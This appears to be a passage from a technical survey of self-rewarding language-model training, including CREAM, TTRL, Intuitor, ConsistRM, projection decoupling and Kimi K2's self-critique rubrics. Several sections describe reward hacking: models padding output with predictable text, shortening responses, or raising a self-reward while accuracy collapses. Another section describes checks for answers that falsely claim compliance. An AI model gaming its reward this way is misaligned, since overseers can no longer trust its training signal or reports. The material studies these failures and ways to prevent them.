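In effect, the label now gives answer 1 a 0.8 probability of being better. Let $h$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO pushes $h$ up without limit, whereas this loss is lowest where $\sigma(h) = C$, here at $h = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If $h$ goes above that value, training lowers it. Giving the ordinary DPO loss a smaller weight would slow the increase in $h$ but not limit it. The soft labels in Constitutional AI work the same way as the ones here, but they come from one judge's probabilities.

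The published algorithm averages $C$ over all prompts and uses that single value for the whole round. If three prompts have rates of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, the model trains on all three pairs with a label of 0.7. The argument for the method was about telling doubtful pairs from clear ones, but CREAM adjusts only how far to trust the judge in each round.

If the average agreement fell below 0.5, the loss would favour the answer that the model ranked last. Wang and colleagues consider near-total disagreement very unlikely. But they report two different agreement rates for CREAM's first comparison, 0.73 and 0.39. If training used the lower rate as its weight, that round taught the model to slightly prefer the answers it had ranked last.

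### Five rounds with and without regularisation

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3 model on about 3,400 human-written examples and then ran the loop on prompts without answers. Most of the prompts came from the training portions of the five benchmarks they later used for testing, which cover school science, social situations and arithmetic. The unregularised loop used the same log-ratio judge as CREAM. These are average accuracies over the five benchmarks:

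| Self-rewarding rounds | Unregularised (%) | CREAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

The unregularised loop gained less than a point and then lost more than 12, while CREAM gained 3.4 points and then lost about one. Most of CREAM's advantage by the fifth round therefore comes from limiting the decline.

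With the weaker Llama-2, two unregularised rounds lowered the average from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. Training with an outside reward model that had access to the correct answers raised it to 59.4%, so CREAM prevented the decline but achieved little of the possible gain. On Llama-3, CREAM did slightly better after two rounds than training with the outside reward model (82.1%).

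Several simpler regularisers also helped Llama-3, though less than CREAM. After two rounds, a penalty on the distance from the reference model reached 81.8%, while DPO with a quarter of its usual weight and averaging the scores of three separately trained judges each reached 81.3%. A control that replaced the measured consistency rate with the best of several hand-set values also reached 81.3%. This last result is hard to explain, because the measured rate is also one number per round, and its second-round value, 0.92, is very close to 0.9, one of the hand-set values tried. Some of CREAM's two-point lead may be variation between runs.

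The previous model also works less well as a second judge for some models than for others. When Wang and colleagues measured agreement with the outside reward model instead, Llama-2 scored 1.3 points higher after one round, but Llama-3 didn't improve.

### How reliable the labels must be

Agreement between rounds can be measured without outside help, but it is only a stand-in for accuracy. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy directly. Their self-reward fidelity compares the model's reward $r_\theta$ with the reward $o$ of a trusted evaluator, both between 0 and 1:

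$$\mathrm{SRF}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big]$$

When verdicts are yes or no, fidelity is the rate at which the judge agrees with GPT-5, the trusted evaluator. The answers being judged come from the current policy, so fidelity can fall because the judge gets worse or because the policy starts to produce answers that the judge can't assess. Errors that the judge shares with GPT-5 count as agreement.

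To test how much fidelity the loop needs, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts, with the model labelling each of its own answers safe or unsafe. In the first round only, they flipped a fixed share of the labels that matched GPT-5's, and they changed nothing else. At the start, GPT-5 rated 89.9% of the model's answers as safe, and the judge's fidelity was 84.8%.

With unchanged labels, three rounds raised answer quality to 92.2%. Correcting wrong labels raised it to 95.6%. Flipping 5% of the correct labels lowered initial fidelity to 80.6% and left a gain of only 0.3 points. The model lost 6.1 points when initial fidelity was 76.3%, and 13.3 points when it was 72.1%. Zhu and colleagues call this a phase-transition region, though the decline is fairly gradual.

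### The frozen-judge control

Bad labels would harm any preference training, even with a fixed judge. Zhu and colleagues used a frozen-judge control to separate that harm from the harm caused by using each updated model as the next judge. Each run had two versions that shared the first update, with the same prompts, answers and flipped labels. After that, one version used the latest model as the judge and the other used a stored copy of the initial model. In both, the policy kept learning and wrote new answers.

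| Initial fidelity (%) | Change from the first update (points) | Further change, judge updated (points) | Further change, judge frozen (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6 | +1.9 | −1.6 | 0 to −0.1 |
| 76.3 | +1.1 | −7.2 | 0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1 | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0 | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The second column is derived from the reported totals by subtraction. At 72.1% fidelity, the flipped labels directly caused a loss of about half a point. Nearly all of the total loss came in the next two rounds, after the label flipping had stopped, and only where the judge kept changing.

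The flipped labels applied to answers, and the loop never trained the model on verdicts, but the same weights produce both. If training on a flipped label makes the model favour an answer with dangerous instructions, it can also make the model more likely to call such answers safe. In the next round, the model then mislabels them on its own across many prompts. The frozen judge never learned from the flipped labels, so its later verdicts were as good as before.

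A formula for one small training step makes this more precise. With learning rate $\eta$, a step that reduces the loss on answers changes the judge's loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{judge}} \approx -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla L_{\text{judge}},\, \nabla L_{\text{answers}} \big\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step along the answer gradient also improves the judge. This fits the run with untouched labels, in which fidelity rose along with answer quality. If wrong labels turn the answer gradient far enough, a step along it makes the judge worse. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a single step and leave open how the effect builds up over many rounds.

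Even with unaltered labels, updating the judge gave a final score only 0.7 points higher than freezing it. About 90% of the answers were already safe, which left little room for improvement. Updating the judge might help more on a harder task.

The point at which self-rewarding becomes harmful also depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B had a fidelity of 71.8% without any tampering, and three ordinary self-rewarding rounds cut its answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4%. With CREAM, quality still collapsed, to 56.4%. Altered training prompts also caused self-rewarding models to collapse, including models trained with CREAM.

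### Keeping policy updates away from the judge

Freezing the judge prevents it from getting worse but also from improving. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise called projection decoupling, which lets the judge change but weakens the parts of each update that would most affect its verdicts.

They start with 16 fixed pairs of a question and an answer, called probes. For each probe $(x_i, y_i)$, they compute how strongly the model leans towards one verdict:

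$$\ell_i(\theta) = \log P_\theta(\text{safe} \mid x_i, y_i) - \log P_\theta(\text{unsafe} \mid x_i, y_i)$$

The gradient of $\ell_i$ is the direction in which a change of weights would move that verdict fastest. At the start of each round, the program collects the 16 gradients and builds a matrix $Q$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning them. It then changes every proposed update $\Delta$ to

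$$\hat\Delta = \Delta - \alpha\, Q Q^{\top} \Delta$$

The term $QQ^{\top}\Delta$ is the part of the update that lies in the sensitive directions, and $\alpha$ is the share of it to remove, normally half. For example, if a model has two weights and its verdicts depend only on the first, an update of (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 4) with $\alpha = 1/2$. The probes don't need correct labels, because the method only has to identify what would change a verdict.

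On ordinary prompts, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's final quality from 45.4% to 84.4% and its fidelity from 44.4% to 67.9%, though both stayed below their starting values. For three stronger models that were already stable, the method lowered quality by 0.2 to 0.3 points. With altered prompts, it improved final quality by 2.9 to 34.5 points in the basic loop and by 1.6 to 24.7 points with CREAM.

Only part of this benefit comes from finding the right directions. On Llama-3.1-8B with altered prompts, the basic loop ended at 74.5% and projection decoupling at 85.2%. A control that removed random directions and matched the size of the updates achieved about half of that gain, reaching 79.9%. A frozen judge did better than both methods, at 87.7%, but on Qwen-2.5-7B it ended 2.3 points behind projection decoupling. Zhu and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for these comparisons.

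The method also can't distinguish updates that would improve the judge from those that would harm it. Measured against GPT-5's labels, 45% of the parts it removed in ordinary training would have made the judge more accurate and 40% less accurate, with the rest unclear. With altered prompts, the shares were 15% and 76%, so the method is most useful when the loop is already going wrong.

### Consistency across votes and over time

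Other stabilisers use different sources of agreement. Co-rewarding, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, takes its reward from agreement across questions or from a slowly updated teacher similar to the averaged self-teacher in SDPO. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses consistency to train a judge rather than a policy. The judge is a generative reward model that reads two answers, writes a critique and picks one.

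For each pair, the model gives eight verdicts, each a vote of −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. ConsistRM adds the average of these votes to the average of the labels that the same pair received earlier in training, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. Suppose five votes favour the first answer and three the second, so the average is −0.25, and the earlier labels were +1, +1, −1 and +1, which average +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the label favours the second answer even though most of the current votes favour the first. Each verdict gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it contradicts it. Among matching verdicts, those whose critiques most resemble the others get another 0.1.

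Qwen3-8B started at an average of 70.9% on five reward-model benchmarks. Training on a plain majority vote raised this to 71.7%, training on human labels to 72.5%, and ConsistRM to 73.5%. Across four models, ConsistRM beat training on human labels by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Removing the memory of earlier labels had the largest effect, lowering the average by about 3 points, compared with just over 1 point for removing either the current votes or the critique reward.

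ConsistRM also reduced position bias. Liang and colleagues counted a comparison as correct only if Qwen3-4B chose the right answer in both orders of presentation. By this measure, ConsistRM raised the model's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 59.9% to 65.2%, while training on human labels raised it to 61.3%.

The method still needed some human labels, which Liang and colleagues used to drop training examples on which all eight of the model's verdicts were already right. The filter keeps any example on which all eight are wrong, and the vote then rewards the wrong verdict.

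### A judge that is consistently wrong

All of these methods treat instability as a sign of a bad judgement, so they can catch random errors but not systematic ones. If a model and its predecessor both rank reassuring medical advice above safe advice, the consistency rate is 1 and CREAM trains on the wrong preference at full strength. A frozen judge keeps the error for the whole run. Projection decoupling makes the error harder to unlearn because it weakens the updates that would change the verdict. In ConsistRM, stored labels from earlier in training can override the model's current judgement even after the model starts to get the answer right.

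Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that such errors are common. After two rounds of CREAM, successive models put 92% of answer pairs in the same order, but the judge's accuracy on pairs with known labels was at most 70%. If both rates applied to the same pairs, the two models would be wrong together on at least 22% of them, because the judge would be wrong on at least 30% and the models would disagree on only 8%. Training also pushes successive models towards agreement, since each one learns from its predecessor's rankings.

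Detecting these errors requires labels from outside the loop, but a rough check needs only a few. In one run, fidelity was 91.1% under full evaluation, and Zhu and colleagues' estimates from samples of 32 labelled answers averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a healthy run from one at 74%, but not 84.8% from 80.6%, the level at which the gains in their flipping experiment had almost disappeared. With 256 labels, the standard deviation fell to 1.1 points.

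## TTRL and Intuitor: reward from agreement and confidence

CREAM uses agreement between two judges to decide how much to trust a ranking. Two methods from spring 2025 drop the ranking and use agreement or confidence as the reward. TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, rewards a response for reaching the model's most common answer. Intuitor rewards the model for being confident as it writes. The model doesn't reread its response or write a verdict in either method.

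### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (2025) starts from questions without an answer key. The model responds to each question $N$ times, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. Each response $y$ then earns

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \mathrm{maj}(y_1,\dots,y_N)\big]$$

which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training continues as it would with a verifiable reward. If five of eight responses give 18 and three give 12, GRPO assigns advantages of about +0.77 to the five and −1.29 to the three.

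The "test time" in the name means that the model trains on the benchmark's own test questions, without their answers. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, list these accuracies before and after TTRL:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 → 3.5 | 0.6 → 28.6 | 7.7 → 63.2 |
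| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 → 36.4 | 12.5 → 71.7 | 50.4 → 88.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.8 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 16.9 | 4.4 → 40.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 |

The gains are large, but some of the starting scores look too low. Responses were limited to 2,560 tokens, which probably explains why Qwen3-4B, a model that reasons at length, started at zero on AIME. Part of its gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

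*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL also improved the vote itself, raising the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 responses from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500. After training, even the model's average single response was right more often than the initial vote. If the model had only learned to repeat its initial majority answers, its accuracy would have matched that of the initial vote.

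### Rewarding confidence

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't suit an essay or a proof. Intuitor, which *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced, needs only the model's token probabilities. Its reward is called self-certainty. For a response of $L$ tokens, with $p_t$ for the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$ and $U$ for the uniform distribution over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

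$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log p_t(v)$$

A term is zero when the model gives every token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities of some tokens approach zero. With a vocabulary of four, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a term of 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The average includes terms from both the reasoning and the answer.

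*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that Intuitor matches GRPO with true answers on mathematics and sometimes generalises better to other tasks. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, ran their own comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on the MATH problems and averaged accuracy over three mathematics and two code benchmarks:

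| Model | Training reward | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | none | 48.34 | 16.98 | 36.92 |
| | true answers | 59.17 | 22.66 | 38.17 |
| | self-certainty | 57.10 | 26.79 | 24.48 |
| 7 billion parameters | none | 42.58 | 9.69 | 47.21 |
| | true answers | 67.14 | 31.45 | 43.17 |
| | self-certainty | 66.46 | 38.51 | 43.04 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding true answers on mathematics and better on code, although the training included no code. It also lowered the smaller model's MMLU-Pro score by 12 points. Before training, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one on GSM8K (43% against 68%), so much of its improvement probably came from learning to format answers as expected.

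Wen and colleagues propose a different internal reward, which is higher for responses that would change the model's weights less if it trained on them, measured by gradient size. The larger model reached 69.77% on mathematics with this reward. The reward works only with a correction for length, because long responses have smaller average gradients. Without the correction, responses grew longer and accuracy collapsed.

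### How the majority reward sharpens

The optimum of the standard KL-penalised objective weights each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Under the majority reward, this factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for responses that reach the majority answer and 1 for all others. If the majority answer starts with total probability $p$, its weight becomes $p\,e^{1/\beta}$ and the weight of everything else stays at $1-p$. Dividing by the total gives the new probability:

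$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with a probability of 40% rises to 64%. It stays there if the reference model is fixed, but rises to 83% and then 93% if the trained model becomes the new reference after each round.

The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. If the 40% answer is wrong and the right one starts at 30%, the right one falls to 18% after one round and 8% after two.

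He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that repeated updates of this kind drive the majority answer's probability to 1. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. They extend the analysis to confidence rewards and conclude that all of them sharpen the model's initial distribution. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

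In one experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, and rewarded responses to which the model gave a high probability. On 22 of the problems, the model only grew more confident in the answer it already preferred. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Some methods change the vote to make a wrong majority less likely. Co-rewarding also asks the model a paraphrase $x'$ of the question and adds the two matches:

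$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \mathrm{maj}(x)\big] + \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \mathrm{maj}(x')\big]$$

Comparing the majority answers to a question and its paraphrase can expose an error caused by the wording. If the model misreads "a quarter of the rest" but understands "a quarter of what was left", the two majorities differ, and neither answer earns the full reward of 2. A wrong answer that wins the majority under both wordings still earns the full reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and adds negative labels that rule out some of the other answers.

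### The rise and the fall

He et al. studied these rewards over long training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on the majority reward worked as well as training on true answers, or slightly better. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which is a form of reward hacking even though no judge scored the answers.

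Five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | Formula | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | match with the most common answer | slow decline |
| Self-certainty | average KL divergence from the uniform distribution | slow decline |
| Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{L}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | repetitive text |
| Trajectory entropy | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | repetitive text |
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | very short responses |

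$H$ is entropy, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on a few possible next tokens. The last reward is a product of probabilities, which shrinks with every token, so it favours short responses. The two entropy rewards are averages, so a model can raise them by padding its response with predictable text.

Tuning delayed collapse until about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, with the most stable settings He and colleagues found. They attribute the timing mainly to the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence tracks correctness. In a comparison of seven models, reward accuracy (how often the self-reward matches the true one) fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps, depending on the model. The models that lasted longest later gained the most from training on true answers. A short run without labels could therefore help developers choose a base model,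 using less than a fifth of the tokens that full training takes.

Their claim that collapse is inevitable goes beyond their results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on another model's long reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout the run. The prior can't be the only thing that determines when collapse happens, because batch size and the number of responses per question also mattered a good deal.

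Self-certainty declined slowly in these runs, but others also doubt that it can sustain improvement. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces the average with votes based on comparing certainty between responses.

### Small sets of problems

He et al. ran 600 steps of majority-vote training on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved half as far from its starting point, in KL divergence, as the model trained on 512.

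Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it solves others. They tested this on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was usually wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on two competition benchmarks had improved. This makes TTRL on a small benchmark safer than the same reward on a large training set, but only in the sense that the model's confident errors are limited to the problems it trained on.

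In a contrasting experiment, He and colleagues had the model check its own work on Countdown, a task similar to the Game of 24 in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then, under a second prompt, gave a yes-or-no verdict on it, which served as the reward. This worked much better than trajectory entropy for both Qwen3 base models they tried. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as the policy started to exploit them, but they recovered and stayed correct more than half the time, while true performance kept rising.

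He and colleagues class this as an external reward, since arithmetic can be checked objectively. But the model itself gave the verdicts, so this is better described as self-criticism on a task where answers are easy to check. The model also had to be able to follow the judging instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two judging prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. These results come from a single puzzle whose answers can be checked with a line of arithmetic, so they are weak evidence that the method would work on tasks where checking is hard.

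### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They offer what they call the first rigorous guarantees for self-rewarding models and argue that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. Their reward is the model's own log-probability, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, and each round uses the current model as the reference. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

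$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the most likely response gains probability and the order never changes. For example, responses with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% move to 46%, 36% and 18% after one round.

Their main theorem covers training on a limited sample. Let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which the model, after $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, gives its own favourite response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors, with high probability

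$$F_T \lesssim \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

When $\delta$ is small, these are the prompts on which the model is not yet nearly certain of its favourite. The term $B_T$ shrinks with each round, while $A$ stays the same. $\kappa_0$ is the average reciprocal of the initial model's probability for its favourite, so it is large when that probability is low. The constant $c$ is the favourite's lowest probability on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is its smallest lead over the runner-up, on a log scale. The theorem assumes that both stay above zero and that the model class contains the best policy.

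The theorem and the experiments don't conflict. He et al. assume a stable majority and show that the model becomes certain of it. Fu et al. assume a clear favourite and bound how often the model fails to become certain of one answer. Both results describe sharpening and neither involves correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer with complete confidence satisfies the theorem. Fu et al. acknowledge that the early rounds aren't aimed at any external preference, but they also call the process self-correcting and a safeguard against collapse, which their theorem doesn't support.

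The claim about a poor start is also weaker than it sounds. Because $c$ covers the initial model too, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$ and $B_T$ is never larger than $A$, so more rounds can at best halve the bound. An unsure initial model still loosens the bound by making $c$ small. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the loop of Yuan and colleagues, whose model scored answers through a judging prompt.

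### Wrong votes that cancel out

TTRL improved its own vote, which sharpening on single problems doesn't explain. Wilson and colleagues argue that the improvement depends on the batch. In GRPO, one update sums the gradients from many prompts, which all share the same weights. In most of their measurements, with 64 to 128 prompts per batch, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little influence on its own problem, and it matters only if many wrong labels shift the weights in the same direction.

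For $B$ vectors of typical length $s$ whose average cosine with each other is roughly $\rho$,

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

Suppose each prompt's true gradient has length 1 and $\rho$ is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured. The sum of the true gradients over 256 prompts then has length 40. If 77 of the labels are wrong and each adds an error of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the errors have a combined length of only 9. If the errors all pointed the same way, their combined length would be 77, almost twice that of the summed true gradients.

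On five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the expected update from majority-vote labels pointed in the same direction as the one from true labels, within the margin of error. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 of the 256 prompts, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

The clearest test used one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and changed only the reward. An alignment of 1 means that the expected update points the same way as with true labels:

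| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward (%) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| True labels, a fifth flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| True labels, a fifth flipped according to length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | – | 0.90 |
| Length alone | – | −0.42 |

Randomly flipping reward labels only makes the update smaller. When the flips follow a rule, here rejecting the longest right responses and accepting the shortest wrong ones, the model learns that rule. Self-certainty has the same problem because it favours confident responses on every prompt. After length was controlled for, its alignment was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

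Faulty outside checkers show the same pattern. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without flips. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python" left a model with 0.6% accuracy instead of 85.6%. But random errors can also cause collapse, as they did for Llama-3.1-8B when 30% of its questions had flipped rewards.

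Although majority labels moved Wilson and colleagues' model in the right direction at each step, they didn't produce the same result as true labels. After 20 steps, majority labels had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, nearly as much as true labels (26.2). But the accuracy of its vote over 64 responses rose by only 2.6 points, against 9.9 with true labels. The errors also built up over the steps slightly faster than chance would predict. These runs ended long before the point at which He and colleagues' most stable runs collapsed, so they explain the early rise in accuracy but provide little evidence about the later collapse.

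Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model sees the same prompts repeatedly. This seems to conflict with the results on small datasets, where problems were repeated most but training didn't collapse. Both can be true if errors build up on a few repeated problems without spreading to others, as happened with the 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong.

Their results also suggest that freezing the judge does not always help. When the initial model supplied the majority labels throughout, the labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them recovered much less of the true update. In Zhu and colleagues' safety experiments, however, freezing the judge prevented large losses. A vote from the current policy seems to help while the policy's errors are scattered, and a frozen judge seems to help once those errors become systematic.

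### Gains without information

Researchers had already found that some Qwen models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues cite this as a limitation, since all their training runs used a Qwen model. In their measurements, the update from a random reward had no consistent relation to the update from the true reward, so a random reward can't teach a model which answers are right. Any improvement must come from something else that training changes, such as answer format or a habit the model already had. Some of the test problems may also have been in the model's original training data.

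The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scores 4.82% on MATH-500 in the study that Gupta and Joshi cite and 63% in Wen and colleagues' tests. Teaching the model only to answer in the expected format could raise its score by nearly 60 points in the first setting but hardly at all in the second.

A self-reward should therefore be judged by its gain over a random reward, not over the untrained model. If TTRL added 40 points in some setting and a random reward added 15, the votes would account for only 25. Neither the TTRL table nor the Intuitor table includes a random-reward baseline. The Llama results suggest that the gains aren't specific to Qwen, though they should be read with the same caution because the smaller Llama model started from a very low score. The gradient measurements are better evidence that the votes carry information, because they compare the votes directly with true labels and with a random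 reward.

### Code

Majority voting is hard to apply to programs because two correct solutions can look different, so comparing them requires running them. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested only confidence rewards. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems and used GRPO with real test cases as the baseline.

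On LiveCodeBench, the token-entropy reward peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, above GRPO's 15.4% at step 100. It then declined, as did the others, and self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200. The models had learned to write shorter responses, which shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to roughly 1,000 or fewer at step 100, while GRPO's stayed at about 5,300. Confidence rose for both correct and incorrect programs, so it became less useful for telling them apart.

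The same model stayed stable under majority voting on mathematics, which is further evidence that the reward and the task matter as well as the model's prior. The decline also contrasts with the gains on code in Wen and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that their base models could improve a lot by answering more decisively, whereas a model that already reasons at length can get worse by losing that reasoning.

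Training directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on those problems fell from 16% to 10%. The size of this set falls between the sizes that He and colleagues found safe and unsafe, although they used a different reward and mathematics problems.

Jin and colleagues also tried confidence training as a warm-up. After 50 steps of self-certainty and 40 of GRPO with real tests, accuracy was 15.1%, about the same as GRPO from scratch. After 105 steps of self-certainty and the same 40 steps of GRPO, it was only 12.0%. A short warm-up might reduce the number of test cases needed, but it didn't produce a better model, and GRPO hadn't repaired the harm from the longer one by the end of the run.

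### Letting a program into the vote

Liao and colleagues keep the majority vote but give some responses more weight. A language model acting as verifier turns each solution into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the output matches the solution's answer, the response counts as $\omega$ votes instead of one:

$$\tilde y = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}\omega & \text{if the check succeeds}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

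Suppose 30 responses answer 12 and 20 answer 18, and two of the first group and 15 of the second pass the check. The plain vote picks 12. With $\omega = 3$, the totals are 34 for 12 and 50 for 18, so training rewards 18.

Averaged over the three benchmarks, the check raised TTRL's scores by 1.5 to 2.9 points across the five models. The largest gain was on AIME with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 15.8% to 20.8%. Many of the other differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but all 15 comparisons favour the checked vote. On MATH-500, the same model gained 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2 points on the hardest, where the majority answer is most often wrong. The check catches calculation errors but is less likely to catch a misread question, because the verifier may reproduce the misreading in its code.

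Jin and colleagues suggest adding true answers for a fraction of the problems as a remedy for collapse, but they didn't test it. Labeling problems at random would correct few of the majority's errors. If the majority is right on 80% of problems and developers label a random tenth, the share of problems with a wrong training label falls only from 20% to 18%. The same labels may be more useful for monitoring how well the majority reward still agrees with the truth, much as Zhu and colleagues estimated fidelity from small samples.

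## Kimi K2: self-judging combined with checkable tasks

In TTRL and Intuitor, nothing outside the model corrects the reward. Developers can instead mix tasks that a program can check with tasks that only the model judges, and use the checkable ones to keep the judge accurate. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 this way, using a method that *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) calls a self-critique rubric reward. The model, released with open weights in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

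### A judge that keeps training

Kimi K2 learned from verifiable rewards on mathematics, logic puzzles, programming contests and software issues from GitHub. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no such check, so there the model ranks its own answers:

1. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on public and in-house preference data teaches the model to judge.
2. The model, as actor, writes several answers to a prompt.
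3. As critic, it compares the answers in pairs against written criteria, called rubrics, and ranks them. The ranking supplies the reward.
4. The model's attempts at checkable tasks continually update the critic.

The core rubrics reward clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery or remarks about the question itself. Two prescriptive rubrics, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid opening with praise or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of requests. As in Constitutional AI, people supply the principles and a model applies them. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its own preferences.

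The Kimi Team expect the updates from checkable tasks to keep the critic up to date with the policy and to improve its judgement on subjective tasks. They don't describe the loss used for these updates. They also don't make clear whether the actor and critic share one set of weights throughout. They describe a model judging its own outputs, but also write about refining "the critic model".

Scoring on the checkable tasks isn't entirely objective either. A language model judges whether answers follow instructions too nuanced for a program to check, and another check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. A separately trained judge looks for factual claims that the context doesn't support. If the critic is also trained on attempts at these tasks, it can learn the other judges' mistakes.

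For each prompt, the actor writes $K$ answers, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

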